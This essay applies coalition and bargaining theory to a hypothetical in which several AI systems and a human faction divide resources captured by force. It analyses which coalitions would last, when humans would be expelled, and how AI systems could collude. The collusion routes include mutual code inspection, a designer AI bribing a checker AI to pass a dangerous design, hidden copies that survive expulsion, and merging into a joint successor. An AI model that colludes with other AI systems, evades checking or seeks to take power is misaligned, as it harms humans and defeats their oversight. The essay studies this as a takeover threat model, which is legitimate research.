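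Butterworth asked what the surplus member would do to avoid expulsion. His example has five equally strong players in a zero-sum game. Three winners gain 30 between them and the two losers lose 15 each. Four winners gain 20 between them and the lone loser loses 20. Each member of a coalition of four therefore gains 5, but three of them could gain 10 each by expelling the fourth.

But the fourth member would go from gaining 5 to losing 15 if expelled, so it has a strong reason to compensate its partners for keeping it. If it gives each of them 6 units, they gain 11 each, which is more than they would get by expelling it, and the fourth member loses 13 instead of 15. Butterworth concluded that rational winners need not shrink their coalition.

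Riker replied that Butterworth's deal would let three players gain 33, when the rules of the game let three players gain only 30. Under the deal, the fourth player loses 13 and the fifth loses 20, a total of 33. By staying together, they could limit their joint loss to 30 and divide it so that the fourth lost 12 and the fifth 18. Both would be better off, so the fourth should refuse to pay such a large bribe.

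A smaller bribe avoids this problem. If the fourth player pays 5 units to each of the other three members of the coalition, those three gain 10 each, the fourth loses 10 and the fifth loses 20. The two losers lose 30 in total and can't both improve on that by combining. The three winners gain as much as they would by expelling the fourth, so they have no reason to prefer either option. Kenneth Shepsle showed in 1974 that this division belongs to the game's stable set. The stable set fixes what the three winners gain, but not the size of the coalition. Shepsle thought that some forces push winning coalitions towards the minimum size but don't necessarily keep them there.

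In an unpublished 1975 paper, Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith found the assumption that Riker's argument needed, which is that every group inside a coalition must receive at least what it could secure on its own. Butterworth's coalition of four has 20 units to divide, so a group of three members gets 15 on average. Any three could secure 30 by themselves, so no division of the 20 units can satisfy every group of three.

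They proved that, in games where a coalition either wins everything or gets nothing, a winning coalition that meets this requirement either is minimal or contains members who would do just as well by staying out. The reasoning is the same as for veto players. If there are 100 units to divide and a winning coalition contains a smaller one that could also win, the smaller one must already hold all 100 units, so the surplus members get nothing.

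Suppose, for example, that A, B, C and H form a coalition in the weak case. A, B and C could win without H, so they must get all 100 units between them, leaving H with nothing. If D formed a coalition with both A and B, D would get all 100 units, because A and D could win without B, and B and D could win without A. A and B would do better to join C than to compete to be D's partner.

Stated carefully, the size principle rules out giving a share to members the coalition does not need, but it still allows large coalitions. AI systems might well sign an agreement that included all of them and several human governments, but any party the others could win without would gain nothing by signing.

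### When losers gain by combining

Whether winners prefer a small coalition also depends on how well the losers can protect themselves by working together. In a variant of Butterworth's example, a lone loser still loses 20, but two losers who work together lose only 10 between them. Three winners then gain only 10, or 3⅓ each, while four gain 20, or 5 each. The three winners would therefore want to recruit one of the losers, because the remaining loser would have no one to work with. This is true even though the game is still zero-sum.

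In this example, a coalition of four can meet McKelvey and Smith's requirement if two losers together would lose 15 or less. If they would lose more, only a coalition of three can meet it. The size principle is best supported when losers gain nothing by combining, so that the pair loses the full 40. Riker's own classification allows for larger coalitions. It includes coalitions whose value rises with size up to a peak, and he concluded only that these would not grow beyond the peak.

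The five-party example meets the condition because losers get nothing whether they combine or not. The condition could easily fail when the spoils are physical. Two excluded AI systems might together be able to defend a group of data centres that neither could defend alone. The winners would then have a reason to include one of them, even though they could win without it.

### Buying more support than a majority

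Under the size principle, a surplus member only reduces what the other members receive. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, showed that a larger coalition can be cheaper if a rival has a last chance to break it up. In their model, two vote buyers make offers one after the other, and the losing buyer always gets a chance to bid for members of the winner's coalition.

Suppose two organisers compete for the support of five equally strong parties, and three are enough to win. Each party supports whichever organiser pays it more, or the first organiser if the payments are equal. The second organiser can spend 30 units on paying parties to leave the first one's coalition. Any party that the first organiser hasn't paid will switch to the second for a tiny payment.

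| Parties that the first organiser pays | Paid parties that the rival must win over | Payment needed per party | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 90 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 60 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 50 |

In a bare majority of three, any member can bring down the coalition by leaving, so the first organiser has to give each one as much as the rival could offer a single party. That is 30 units each, or 90 in total. If all five parties join, the rival has to win over three of them and split its 30 units among them. The first organiser then has to give each party only 10 units, or 50 in total, so including two more parties than it needs saves it 40 units.

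Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out when the cheapest coalition is a bare majority and when it includes everyone, depending on how strongly the voters initially favour one side. He also found an incorrect condition in Groseclose and Snyder's original paper. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and repaired their result by also assuming that the winner does not bribe every member of its coalition. The error does not affect the basic point that surplus members can be worth their price.

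This gives a human faction, H, another possible way into the winning coalition, but not in the weak case. There, A, B and C gain no protection by adding H, a null player, because D still has to win over only one of the three. In the strong case, D is the natural organiser. A rival coalition would need A, B, C and H together, so it would have to win over every party that D had paid. Against a rival with 30 units to spend, D must therefore pay 30 in total, whether to one party or to all four. H could get 30 as D's only partner, 7.5 as one of four, or nothing if D chose somebody else.

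The argument also depends on the rival having a last chance to attack. If the first three parties to agree could bind themselves at once, they would have no later attack to insure against, and a bare majority would be enough.

### Allies after a victory

Riker looked for evidence in large coalitions because they should show the pressure to shrink most clearly. One was the Democratic-Republican Party in the United States, which had almost no opposition between 1816 and 1828, after the Federalists had virtually disappeared. When Jackson took office in 1829, nearly everybody claimed to belong to his coalition. He drove some members out and confronted those who opposed him, and Riker interpreted this as an effort to reduce the coalition to a useful size. Riker gave two other American examples, from the 1850s and from the end of Reconstruction. The examples fit his account, but he chose them himself,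 and the Democratic-Republicans took more than ten years to split, which suggests that the pressure to shrink was not irresistible.

Riker's wartime cases are closer to the capture of resources by AI systems. A coalition that wins a total war removes its opponent and so becomes a coalition of everyone who still matters. Riker argued that its members will then begin to quarrel if they continue to think in zero-sum terms. He examined the aftermath of the Napoleonic Wars and the two World Wars, and concluded that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory".

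In *Victims of Success?*, Davis reexamined these three cases and added two more. He was mainly testing a similar claim from international relations, that victorious allies turn against each other because each fears the others' gains.

| War | What the victors did afterwards | What became of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia renewed their alliance in 1815 and admitted France in 1818 | They cooperated in some form until the Crimean War |
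| Crimean War | Austria, Britain and France jointly guaranteed the peace treaty in 1856 | There were strains, but no immediate break |
| War against Denmark, 1864 | Prussia took Schleswig and Austria took Holstein | Prussia and Austria were at war within two years |
| First World War | Britain and France disagreed about German reparations, then signed the Locarno agreements with Germany in 1925 | They did not form alliances against each other |
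| Second World War | The victors divided Germany | The Western allies and the Soviet Union became rivals |

Davis found clear evidence of states forming alliances against a former partner only after 1945, and even then he thought the dispute over communist governments in Eastern Europe mattered more than the balance of power. The settlement after Napoleon is particularly hard to reconcile with Riker's claim that winning coalitions shrink, because the victors stayed together and added the country they had defeated.

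The Danish case is less reassuring than Davis's count suggests. He does not treat it as a quarrel over the spoils, because Austria and Prussia had divided them and their real conflict was about who would unify Germany. But Austria kept its share only until Prussia was ready to fight. A party deciding whether to join a coalition would care how long it could keep its share, whatever its partner's motive for taking it.

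Five cases can't settle the question, and the victors in each still had something to fear. In 1815 they feared renewed French aggression. AI systems that had completely disarmed humans might have no such reason to stay together, but a human faction that remained dangerous could help keep its opponents united.

### Governments in Denmark and Western Europe

Parliaments offer far more cases. *The Parliamentary Basis of Danish Governments* (Damgaard, 1969), one of the early tests, covered Denmark from 1901 to 1968. Damgaard counted majority governments as winning coalitions, and also minority governments together with the outside parties that regularly kept them in office.

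The principle did poorly when coalitions were measured in seats. They had exactly the majority they needed in only four election periods, and between 1 and 9 seats more in the others. However, Danish parties act as blocs, so a coalition can't drop a few surplus members of parliament and keep the rest of their party. When Damgaard treated whole parties as the coalition's members, every winning coalition formed after the elections from 1906 onwards was a minimum winning one, apart from the all-party governments of the 1940s.

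Those all-party governments support Riker too. Denmark's parties governed together during the German occupation and formed another all-party government after the liberation in May 1945. It lasted barely half a year, and its own ministers called it a debating society. A Liberal government then took over with the support of two other parties, and the three together had exactly a minimal majority.

The Danish record supports the stricter version of the principle much less strongly. In 1968 the Radicals joined the Liberals and Conservatives, although a coalition with the Social Democrats would have been smaller. Damgaard found that coalitions followed a fixed ordering of the parties, and that a party generally cooperated only with its neighbours. After six elections, no lasting winning coalition formed. The weak support matters for H in the strong case, because only the stricter version favours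 a coalition of D and H over one of D and A.

The most recent large comparison is less favourable to Riker. Improta (2023), in *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, classified 698 governments in 20 countries between 1945 and 2021.

| Type of government | Share of the 698 |
|---|---|
| Oversized coalition | 31% |
| Minimum winning coalition of several parties | 28.5% |
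| One party with a majority | 16.5% |
| One party without a majority | 13.4% |
| Several parties without a majority | 10.5% |

Minimum winning coalitions were not the most common type, so the principle is false as a law about governments. Improta cites an earlier study of 17 countries that found a similar share, 30.5%.

The view is more accurate as a claim about a tendency. A single party with a majority also counts as a minimum winning coalition, since nobody wins if it leaves. Counting these governments, 45% of all governments and 59% of those with a majority were minimal. Among majority coalitions of several parties, 48% were minimal. In the weak case of the five-party example, only 4 of the 16 possible winning coalitions are minimal, so choosing among them at random would give a minimal one 25% of the time. In the strong case, the figure would be 31%. Real parliaments differ from one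 another and from the example, but the comparison suggests that minimal coalitions are more common than they would be by chance.

Minimum winning coalitions made up almost 80% of governments in Austria and Germany but none in Switzerland, where a standing arrangement has kept the main parties in government together. Lenine notes that Riker's model cannot explain this variation because it contains no institutions. Improta also found that oversized coalitions became more common relative to minimal ones during economic trouble, perhaps because parties wanted to share the blame.

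Governments without a majority are harder to explain, because by Riker's definition they haven't won. They make up 24% of Improta's cases, and about one third of all governments according to Thürk and Stecker's *Flexible, stable and effective?*. Some are in effect winning coalitions, like the Danish governments that relied on parties outside the government. The Loop's *It's time we rescued minority governments from their reputation for instability* reports that minority governments with a public support agreement last as long as majority ones. Others have no such agreement and survive by finding votes bill by bill.

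### How cabinets differ from spoils

Parties in parliament care about what the government does as well as who holds office. A party may prefer a rival's minority government to a coalition with a party whose policies it dislikes more, or it may stay out because it expects voters to punish it for joining. In a pure division of spoils, no player has a reason to turn down a free share. The many minority governments are therefore little evidence about whether three AI systems would let a fourth, weaker one keep the prize.

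Parties' policy preferences can also make coalitions larger than Riker expected. Parties that already have enough seats may still include one whose views lie between theirs, because it makes agreement easier. AI systems might similarly form larger coalitions if they cared about how the others used their shares. The transferable-utility assumption would then fail, because the value of a unit of computing hardware to the other systems would depend on which system held it.

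Parties outside a government also keep a good deal of influence. Damgaard observes that most Danish government bills passed unanimously or by broad agreement, even though the coalitions behind the governments were small. The losing parties keep their seats and votes in parliament, which a cabinet normally cannot take away while in office, and they can win the next election.

AI systems that took all the spoils might be able to do that by turning the resources into power. Each winner would then have more to gain from removing unneeded partners, but also more to fear if its coalition proved too small, which is a reason to keep some extra partners. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin reject the pairing of D and H for a related reason, that D could expel H as soon as the two had won.

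Riker's model also assumed that no decision would be so bad for the losers that they would rather leave the group than accept it. A party that loses an election can usually accept the result because it expects another chance. An AI system or a human faction facing permanent exclusion might prefer to fight, and the winners might then have to give it a share even though they did not need its support to win.

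## The view that coalitions held together by force settle at a stable size

In a legislature, the losers keep their votes, so a winning coalition that has shed its surplus members can't expel any more without losing its majority. AI systems that had taken resources by force might be able to disarm the losers. A majority of the remaining power would then be enough to expel someone else, so a party invited to join the winners would have to consider whether it would be expelled next. Several economists have shown that this fear can stop the expulsions, sometimes while the ruling group still includes quite weak parties.

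Economists have modelled coalitions held together by force in two ways. In Jordan's pillage games, coalitions take one another's wealth, and wealth is itself a source of power. In a model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, each party's power is fixed and coalitions expel members entirely.

### When wealth is a source of power

A pillage game starts from a *power function*, which gives every coalition a number that depends on its members and on what they hold. Jordan imposes three conditions:

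- Adding members never reduces a coalition's power.
- A coalition's power does not fall if none of its members' holdings fall.
- A coalition's power rises if all of its members' holdings rise.

One division can replace another if, before the change, the parties that would gain are together more powerful than the parties that would lose. Parties whose shares stay the same take no side. Suppose power equals wealth, and X holds 60 units, Y holds 40 and Z holds nothing. X can take Y's 40 units, and then nobody can take anything from X. Under majority rule, by contrast, a party has one vote whether it holds 0 units or 100, so Y and Z could then outvote X and take everything.

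If everyone knows who would win, the weaker side can hand over the goods without a fight. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, compare such contests to merchant ships surrendering to pirates.

Because wealth brings power, the core is no longer always empty. Jordan proved that a division is in the core exactly when each party that holds anything is at least as powerful as all the others together, and each party that holds nothing is less powerful than all the others together. If a party with some wealth were weaker than the rest combined, they could take its share and split it. When power equals wealth, any party that holds something must therefore hold at least half of the spoils, so the core contains only divisions in which one party holds all 100 units or two parties hold 50 each.

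### Three parties when wealth is power

Jordan found that the three-party version of this game has exactly one stable set, with nine divisions.

| Division | Number of ways to arrange it | In the core? |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 0, 0) | 3 | Yes |
| (50, 50, 0) | 3 | Yes |
| (50, 25, 25) | 3 | No |

In the last kind, every party keeps something. Suppose X holds 50 units and Y and Z hold 25 each. X can't rob the other two if they resist together, since each side has 50 units of power. X and Y could rob Z, with 75 units of power against 25. But X would help only if it gained, and any gain would take it above 50, which would let it rob Y as well. Y therefore does better to leave Z alone.

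No other division belongs to the set, as three cases show. If one party holds more than 50, it can take everything, which leads to (100, 0, 0). If nobody holds 50 or more, any two parties together hold more than 50, so they can rob the third and take 50 each. In the remaining case, one party holds exactly 50 and the other two share the rest unequally. The richer of those two can then rob the poorer, which leads to (50, 50, 0).

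An equal three-way split is therefore unstable, although (50, 25, 25) is stable. From an equal split, X and Y can take Z's third, which leaves them with 50 each and neither able to rob the other. With more parties, an equal split is in the stable set only if the number of parties sharing it is a power of two (one, two, four, eight and so on).

These results depend on how parties combine their power. Suppose a party's power is the square root of its wealth, so that the first few units add the most. A rich party then needs two thirds of the spoils to balance two poor parties together. According to Rowat and Kerber, the division in which everyone keeps something becomes (66⅔, 16⅔, 16⅔). Giving the poor more power for each unit they hold makes this stable division more unequal. Jordan also considered a game in which a coalition is only as powerful as its richest member, so allies add nothing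 to one another's strength. In that game, an equal split among any number of parties is stable. AI systems that could not coordinate an attack would be in roughly this position.

### Why a stable set contains only finitely many divisions

Jordan proved that every stable set in a pillage game is finite, whereas the discriminatory stable sets of ordinary majority rule contain infinitely many divisions. Kerber and Rowat (2011) restate the argument in *A Ramsey Bound on Stable Sets in Jordan Pillage Games*.

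Suppose a stable set contained four divisions, and the same parties gained and the same parties lost at each step from the first to the fourth. The gainers' power would rise at every step and the losers' power would fall. At the second division, the gainers can't be stronger, because they could then move the group to the third, and the losers can't be stronger, because they could then move it back to the first. The two sides must therefore be equal in power at the second division and, by the same reasoning, at the third. But the gainers became stronger and the losers weaker between the two divisions, so the sides can't be equal at both.

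Because there are only finitely many ways to choose who gains and who loses, an infinite set of divisions would have to contain four of the forbidden kind, by Frank Ramsey's theorem about patterns in large collections. Kerber and Rowat's resulting limit on the number of divisions is very loose, at least 16,129 for three parties. They lowered it to 15 for three-party games in which the same rule determines every party's power, power changes smoothly with wealth, and a coalition always becomes more powerful when it gains a member who has some power alone.

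Jordan also showed that every stable set can be read as a core for farsighted parties. If everyone shares the same expectation about what would follow each robbery, a coalition compares its present shares with the shares it expects at the end. At (50, 25, 25), Y expects a robbery of Z to end with X holding everything, so Y refuses to take part. Parties that looked only one step ahead would treat the same division as unstable.

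### Parties with strength of their own

Some of an AI system's power might not depend on its holdings. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) gives each party a fixed strength, which could come from internal cohesion or a central location. A party's power is this strength plus its wealth, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers.

Suppose three parties with strengths of 300, 280 and 260 are dividing 100 units. Any two can overpower the third whatever it holds, so the core is empty. The stable set consists of the three even splits between two parties, as it does for three equal parties under majority rule. The strongest party gets no more than the others because 50 units raise the weakest party's power from 260 to 310, so it can defend itself against a rival with a strength of 300 and no units.

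If the weakest party's strength is 240 instead, the same 50 units raise its power only to 290. The strongest party can take those units, and no stable set exists. In general, when the core is empty, the even splits are stable only if the strongest party's advantage over the weakest is at most half of the spoils. Within that limit, the size of the advantage doesn't affect the shares.

A party that is stronger than the other two by more than the whole prize takes everything. Stable divisions in which everyone keeps something exist only when no party has any fixed strength, or when a single party does and its strength is at least a third of the prize but less than the whole. If that strength is 50, for example, the strong party holds 25 units and the others hold 37.5 each, so both sides have a power of 75.

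Even in these situations, the stable set also contains divisions that leave somebody with nothing. For many combinations of strengths, no stable set exists, so the theory makes no prediction. Pillage games therefore give a weak human faction little reason to expect protection. The divisions that would protect it depend on an exact balance of power, and even then the parties could just as well settle on a division that doesn't protect it.

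### Coalitions that would not expel their own members

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) gives a more definite answer. In its model, each party has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition with more than half of a group's power can expel the rest of the group. Expelled parties lose their share and their power for good. The remaining members divide the spoils in proportion to their power, and may then expel someone else.

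A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no subgroup could expel the others and would itself last. This sounds circular, but we can work it out by starting with the smallest groups:

1. A single party is self-enforcing, since it has nobody to expel.
2. For a larger group, list every smaller group inside it that has more than half of its power and is self-enforcing.
3. If the list is empty, the whole group is self-enforcing and everyone stays. Otherwise, the group on the list with the least total power expels the rest and rules.

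The group with the least power wins in the last step because its members share in proportion to what they bring, as parties do under Gamson's law.

| Powers in the group | Self-enforcing subgroups with more than half the power | Who rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 4 | 4 alone |
| 3, 4, 5 | None | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7 and 10 | 4, 7 and 10 |

Two parties never last together unless their powers are exactly equal, because the stronger can always expel the weaker. This keeps the group with powers 3, 4 and 5 together. Any two of the three could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be alone with a stronger partner, so it refuses and nobody can assemble a majority.

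When a party with power 10 joins these three, they expel it, because they have 12 units of power between them and know they can stay together afterwards. The newcomer could form a majority with any one of them, but it would dominate any one or two partners, so the strongest party is the only one that nobody can safely join.

In the group with powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three weaker parties also have enough power to expel the strongest, with 13 units against 10. But the party with power 7 would then have more than half of what remained and could expel the other two, so those two prefer not to expel the strongest. The parties with powers 4, 7 and 10 can trust one another more, since none has more than half of their combined 21 units, and they expel the party with power 2. Whether the strongest or the weakest member is in danger therefore depends on how evenly power is spread among the others.

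### Groups of 1, 3, 7 or 15

If the parties are nearly equal in power, whether a coalition lasts depends only on its size. A coalition of two doesn't last, because one party is slightly stronger and expels the other. A coalition of three lasts because no single party has more than half of the power. In a group of four, five or six, there are three members who together have more than half of the power and would last on their own, so they expel the others. In a group of seven, three members are too few to do this, so the group lasts. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin showed that the self-enforcing sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, where each size is one more than twice the previous one.

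A coalition of ten nearly equal AI systems would therefore shrink to seven and stay there, while a coalition of six would shrink to three. The remaining systems would stay together even if they did not like or trust one another, because no subgroup able to take over could hold itself together afterwards.

For exactly equal parties, the same rule gives sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which match the equal splits in Jordan's game. Two equal parties can last because neither has more than half of the power, but if one became even slightly stronger, it could expel the other. Real AI systems would hardly ever be exactly equal, so the series that starts 1, 3, 7 is more relevant.

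Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin proved something similar about membership. Leaving exact ties aside, a self-enforcing coalition stops being self-enforcing when any one party joins or leaves. If a newcomer joins, either the old members or the newcomer has more than half of the combined power. The stronger side is self-enforcing and can expel the other. Now suppose a member leaves and the remaining members are self-enforcing. By the same argument, adding the departed member back would produce a coalition that is not self-enforcing, which contradicts the assumption that the original coalition was.

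A stable group would therefore start a new round of expulsions if another AI system joined it, however weak that system was, or if a member failed or was shut down. Small changes in the existing members' powers usually matter less, because most coalitions win or lose by more than a small margin.

### The five parties under this rule

In the five-party example, A, B, C and D have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. H has a power of 1 in the weak case and 2.5 in the strong case.

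The weak case takes only one step. A, B and C are the self-enforcing group with powers 3, 4 and 5, and together they have 12 of the 23 units of power. No winning coalition has less total power, so they expel D and H and rule. Riker's stricter principle also picks this coalition, but its being self-enforcing is a reason to think it would last.

In the strong case, all five parties stay because none of the 15 smaller winning coalitions is self-enforcing. Ten of them have two or three members, always including D. D has more than half of the power in each, so it would expel its partners. The other five have four members.

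| Four-party coalition | Total power | Who would rule after the fifth party's expulsion | Who would lose by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 22 | A, B and C | D |
| A, B, C and H | 14.5 | A, B and H | C |
| A, B, D and H | 19.5 | D | A, B and H |
| A, C, D and H | 20.5 | A, C and H | D |
| B, C, D and H | 21.5 | B, C and H | D |

Any smaller coalition that won would then break up, so all five parties stay. This is true even of D and H, the pair that Riker's stricter principle selects.

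The strongest party, D, has a particular reason to protect the humans, H. Suppose A, B and C want to expel H. They have only 12 units of power, so they need D's help. If D helped, the three would then have 12 of the remaining 22 units and could expel D as well. D refuses because H's presence keeps the other three below a majority.

Whether H avoids expulsion depends on its power. If its power is below 2, A, B and C can win by themselves, and they expel H and D. Between 2 and 4, all five stay, except for a tie at exactly 3. Just above 4, B, C and H can form a self-enforcing coalition and rule without A and D. In this example, the humans avoid expulsion once they have enough power to turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

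The fear of being expelled next protects H's place in the group, but it protects H's wealth only if that wealth contributes to H's power. H gets about 10 of the 100 units because the model divides spoils in proportion to power. If the others could take H's units without reducing its power, D would have no reason to object, because H would still keep A, B and C below a majority.

### If outsiders keep their power or nobody looks ahead

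In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin compared three sets of assumptions for the group of three parties with powers 3, 4 and 5. If expelled parties lose their votes and everyone looks ahead, all three stay. If expelled parties keep their votes, the parties with powers 3 and 4 rule. They don't turn on each other, because expelling a partner takes a majority of all 12 units of power, which neither has alone. If the parties are short-sighted, only one remains.

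In the five-party example, we can again assume that the parties divide spoils in proportion to their power and that the lightest winning coalition forms at each step, with no party looking ahead to later steps.

| Assumption | Powers 3, 4 and 5 | Weak case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expelled lose their say, and parties look ahead | All three | A, B and C | All five |
| Outsiders keep their say | 3 and 4 | A, B and C | D and H |
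| The expelled lose their say, and parties are short-sighted | 4 | B | D |

In the strong case, H's outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. If outsiders keep their power, H can safely join D and take 20 units, because A, B and C can still help H if D turns on it. If D can disarm the outsiders and H doesn't anticipate this, H helps D win and is then at D's mercy. In the weak case, H gets nothing under any of the three assumptions.

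Foresight here means looking several moves ahead and expecting rivals to choose the replies they prefer. Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, point out that older definitions let a party hope for a reply that its rival has no reason to choose. Suppose one party can end the present arrangement, and another then picks between two outcomes. The first party would gain from one of them, but the second party prefers the other. Under a standard definition, the first party's hope of gaining is enough to make the present arrangement unstable.

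A would make this mistake if it joined D expecting D to stop after expelling the others. Dutta and Vohra require everyone to share the same expectations and each coalition to make the best move open to it. They propose two versions of this requirement, and only the stronger one yields exactly the outcome of the 2008 model. AI systems would therefore need to reason well about one another's next moves, and know that the others did too, before the fear of being expelled next could reliably protect anyone.

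Research on dictatorships gives some support to the idea that the main danger comes from inside the ruling group. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites Milan Svolik's estimate that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. It also cites Newson and Trebbi, who argue that in many such regimes several factions hold power because none can defeat the others. This resembles the strong case, in which nobody can safely start an expulsion. The coup figures are much weaker evidence for particular sizes such as three or seven, since a coup can replace the ruler and leave the rest of the group in place.

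The same survey mentions violent comebacks by people who had lost power. The 2008 model assumes these don't happen, but it isn't clear that AI systems could prevent them. An expelled system might have hidden copies of itself, or allies among the people who run its hardware. It would then keep some influence as an outsider, and the ruling group's calculations would be closer to those in the second row of the table.

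### When power is uncertain or grows

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume that everyone knows how powerful each party is. In the strong case, small errors could have serious consequences. If D's power were 9.4 instead of 10, A, B and C would have 12 of 23.9 units, slightly more than half. They could expel both D and H and last on their own. H's safety therefore depends on the strength of D, an AI system H doesn't control, and on the other systems' estimates of that strength.

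Power might also change as the winners use the spoils. If each party turned its share into power at the same rate, a proportional division would leave their relative power unchanged. A group with powers 3, 4 and 5 might grow to 30, 40 and 50, but it would still be self-enforcing, since the rule depends only on relative power.

An equal division would break up a group that a less equal one would preserve. Suppose the five parties in the strong case took 20 units each, and every unit added one unit of power. A, B, C, D and H would then have powers of 23, 24, 25, 30 and 22.5. They would be nearly equal, and five is not one of the sizes that last. A, B and H, the three weakest, would have 69.5 of the 124.5 units of power and could expel C and D, so C and D would have good reason to oppose an equal division from the start.

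Different rates of growth would destabilize the group even after a proportional division. Suppose C learns to use its hardware much better than A and B do. Once C's power exceeds 7, it has more than half of the group's power and can expel both partners. If B foresees this, it will want to expel C first. A might as well help, although B would then be free to expel A. The group could therefore collapse well before C had a majority.

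Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) studies a related problem, in which a change of ownership can increase production but also shifts power. For example, land reform might raise total output but leave the original owners without the power to insist on compensation, so they would block it even if it created enough wealth to compensate them fully. AI systems could have the same problem with computing hardware. Suppose C could get twice as much work from a data centre as D. D would still refuse to hand it over if C could then use its added power to keep all of the gains.

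Jordan's model makes power depend on who owns what, but it does not model a race in which power builds up year after year. If AI systems expected such a race, they could rely less on the present balance of power to judge whom they could safely join.

### What reliable promises would change

All these results assume that no party can make a binding commitment. D can't win A's help in the strong case by promising to keep A as a partner, because D would gain by breaking the promise once the others were gone. Giving A resources in advance wouldn't help either, since D could take them back.

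Suppose the AI systems could make binding promises to one another but not to humans. A and D together have 13 units of power, enough to win in the strong case. They could promise never to expel each other and then expel B, C and H. Dividing the resources in proportion to power would give A 23 units and D 77, compared with about 12 and 41 if all five parties stayed in the group. H had stayed in because D feared being expelled next, and a reliable promise from A would remove that fear.

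Binding promises would not always hurt humans. If D could also commit itself to H, it would prefer H to A because H is lighter, and H would get about twice what it gets when all five stay. In the weak case, promises would change nothing under proportional sharing, because A, B and C would still prefer one another to D. A human faction with real bargaining power should therefore worry most about commitments that AI systems can make to one another but not credibly to humans.

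## The view that AI systems would share among themselves and leave humans out

Some writers on AI risk expect AI systems to make binding commitments to one another that humans can't join, which are the kind a human faction should worry about most. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined humanity sharing the world with twenty superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human), all with different goals. He thought the obvious outcome was that the twenty would "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Their deals would depend on reasoning about one another's code, which humans can't do reliably.

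The view still has supporters. In the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Lukas Finnveden wrote that several superintelligences with goals opposed to ours would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and "divide the spoils". Supporters give good reasons to think that such systems could keep an agreement with one another, but they have said much less about why the agreement would include every AI system.

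### Inspecting each other's minds

In an example from *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines humans using one AI system to check another's designs. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, while the checker's goal is paperclips. The designer produces a dangerous design and commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets it through. The designer doesn't need to know the checker's goal, but the checker must be able to verify the commitment.

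Suppose humans offer the checker 10 units to report the design, and the checker thinks the designer will keep its promise with probability p. If the plan is sure to work, letting the design through is worth 50p units to the checker, so it will report the design only if p is below 20%. If the checker can read the designer's mind and see that the promise is real, p is close to 1, and humans would have to offer about 50 units to change the checker's decision.

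This example suits the view unusually well because either system can veto the plan, which puts every division of the gains between them in the core. If three equal systems, X, Y and Z, divided 100 units by majority vote, inspection would let X and Y bind themselves to (50, 50, 0) and shut out Z. Inspection makes promises reliable no matter who makes them, so it can help a narrow coalition of AI systems as much as a broad one.

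A broad coalition is more likely if capturing the resources requires every system. Each system then has a veto until the capture is over, and inspection would let it use that veto to secure a share that a majority couldn't later take back. But if a majority could carry out the capture alone, no system would have a veto, and they would again compete for partners.

### Building a joint successor

AI systems could also avoid having to trust each other by building a new system together. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, and pay the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge, and risk managers pursuing their own interests. Dai suggested that AI systems might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because the AI systems could create a third system to pursue their combined goals.

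In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AI systems able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped that AI systems would do so with the same laws that protected human property, which would let humans live comfortably on their savings.

In the usual version of this idea, which Thane Ruthenis describes in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, the successor pursues a weighted sum of the original systems' goals. If U measures how well an outcome satisfies each system, the successor maximises

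w(X) U(X) + w(Y) U(Y) + w(Z) U(Z),

where the weights w add up to 1. The systems then hand over all their resources to it.

The shares depend on these weights and on how much each system values additional units. If every unit adds equally to a system's satisfaction, however much it already has, a successor with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would give all 100 units to X, which has the highest weight. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of a system's share, the same weights lead to a division of 40, 30 and 30. Systems that value every unit equally would have to write the shares themselves into the successor's goals to get that division.

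Once X and Y have merged, Z can't tempt Y away, because Y no longer exists as a separate party. The merger therefore ends recontracting. But before X and Y merge, Z can offer Y a merger on better terms, and X can then make a better offer to Z. They are competing for shares in the merged system, and the core is empty for the same reason as when they competed for the resources directly.

In the five-party example, A, B, C and D have power 3, 4, 5 and 10, and H has 1 in the weak case or 2.5 in the strong case. If a merged system has the combined power of its members, the outcome depends heavily on which parties merge first.

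| Systems that merge | Weak case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | They take everything | They take everything |
| A and B | Any two of AB, C and D can win, and H is a null player | D can win with any one of AB, C and H, and those three can win together |
| A, B and C | They take everything | Any two of ABC, D and H can win |

Any merger with a majority ends the game, and its members have no reason to invite anyone else. In the strong case, A, B and C fall just short of a majority, and their merger makes H much more valuable because H can then give either side a majority. If the parties joined a coalition in random order, H would be pivotal one time in ten before the merger and one time in three after it. AI systems that merged in stages could therefore strengthen the humans' position before reaching a majority.

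### Enforcing a deal and agreeing on one

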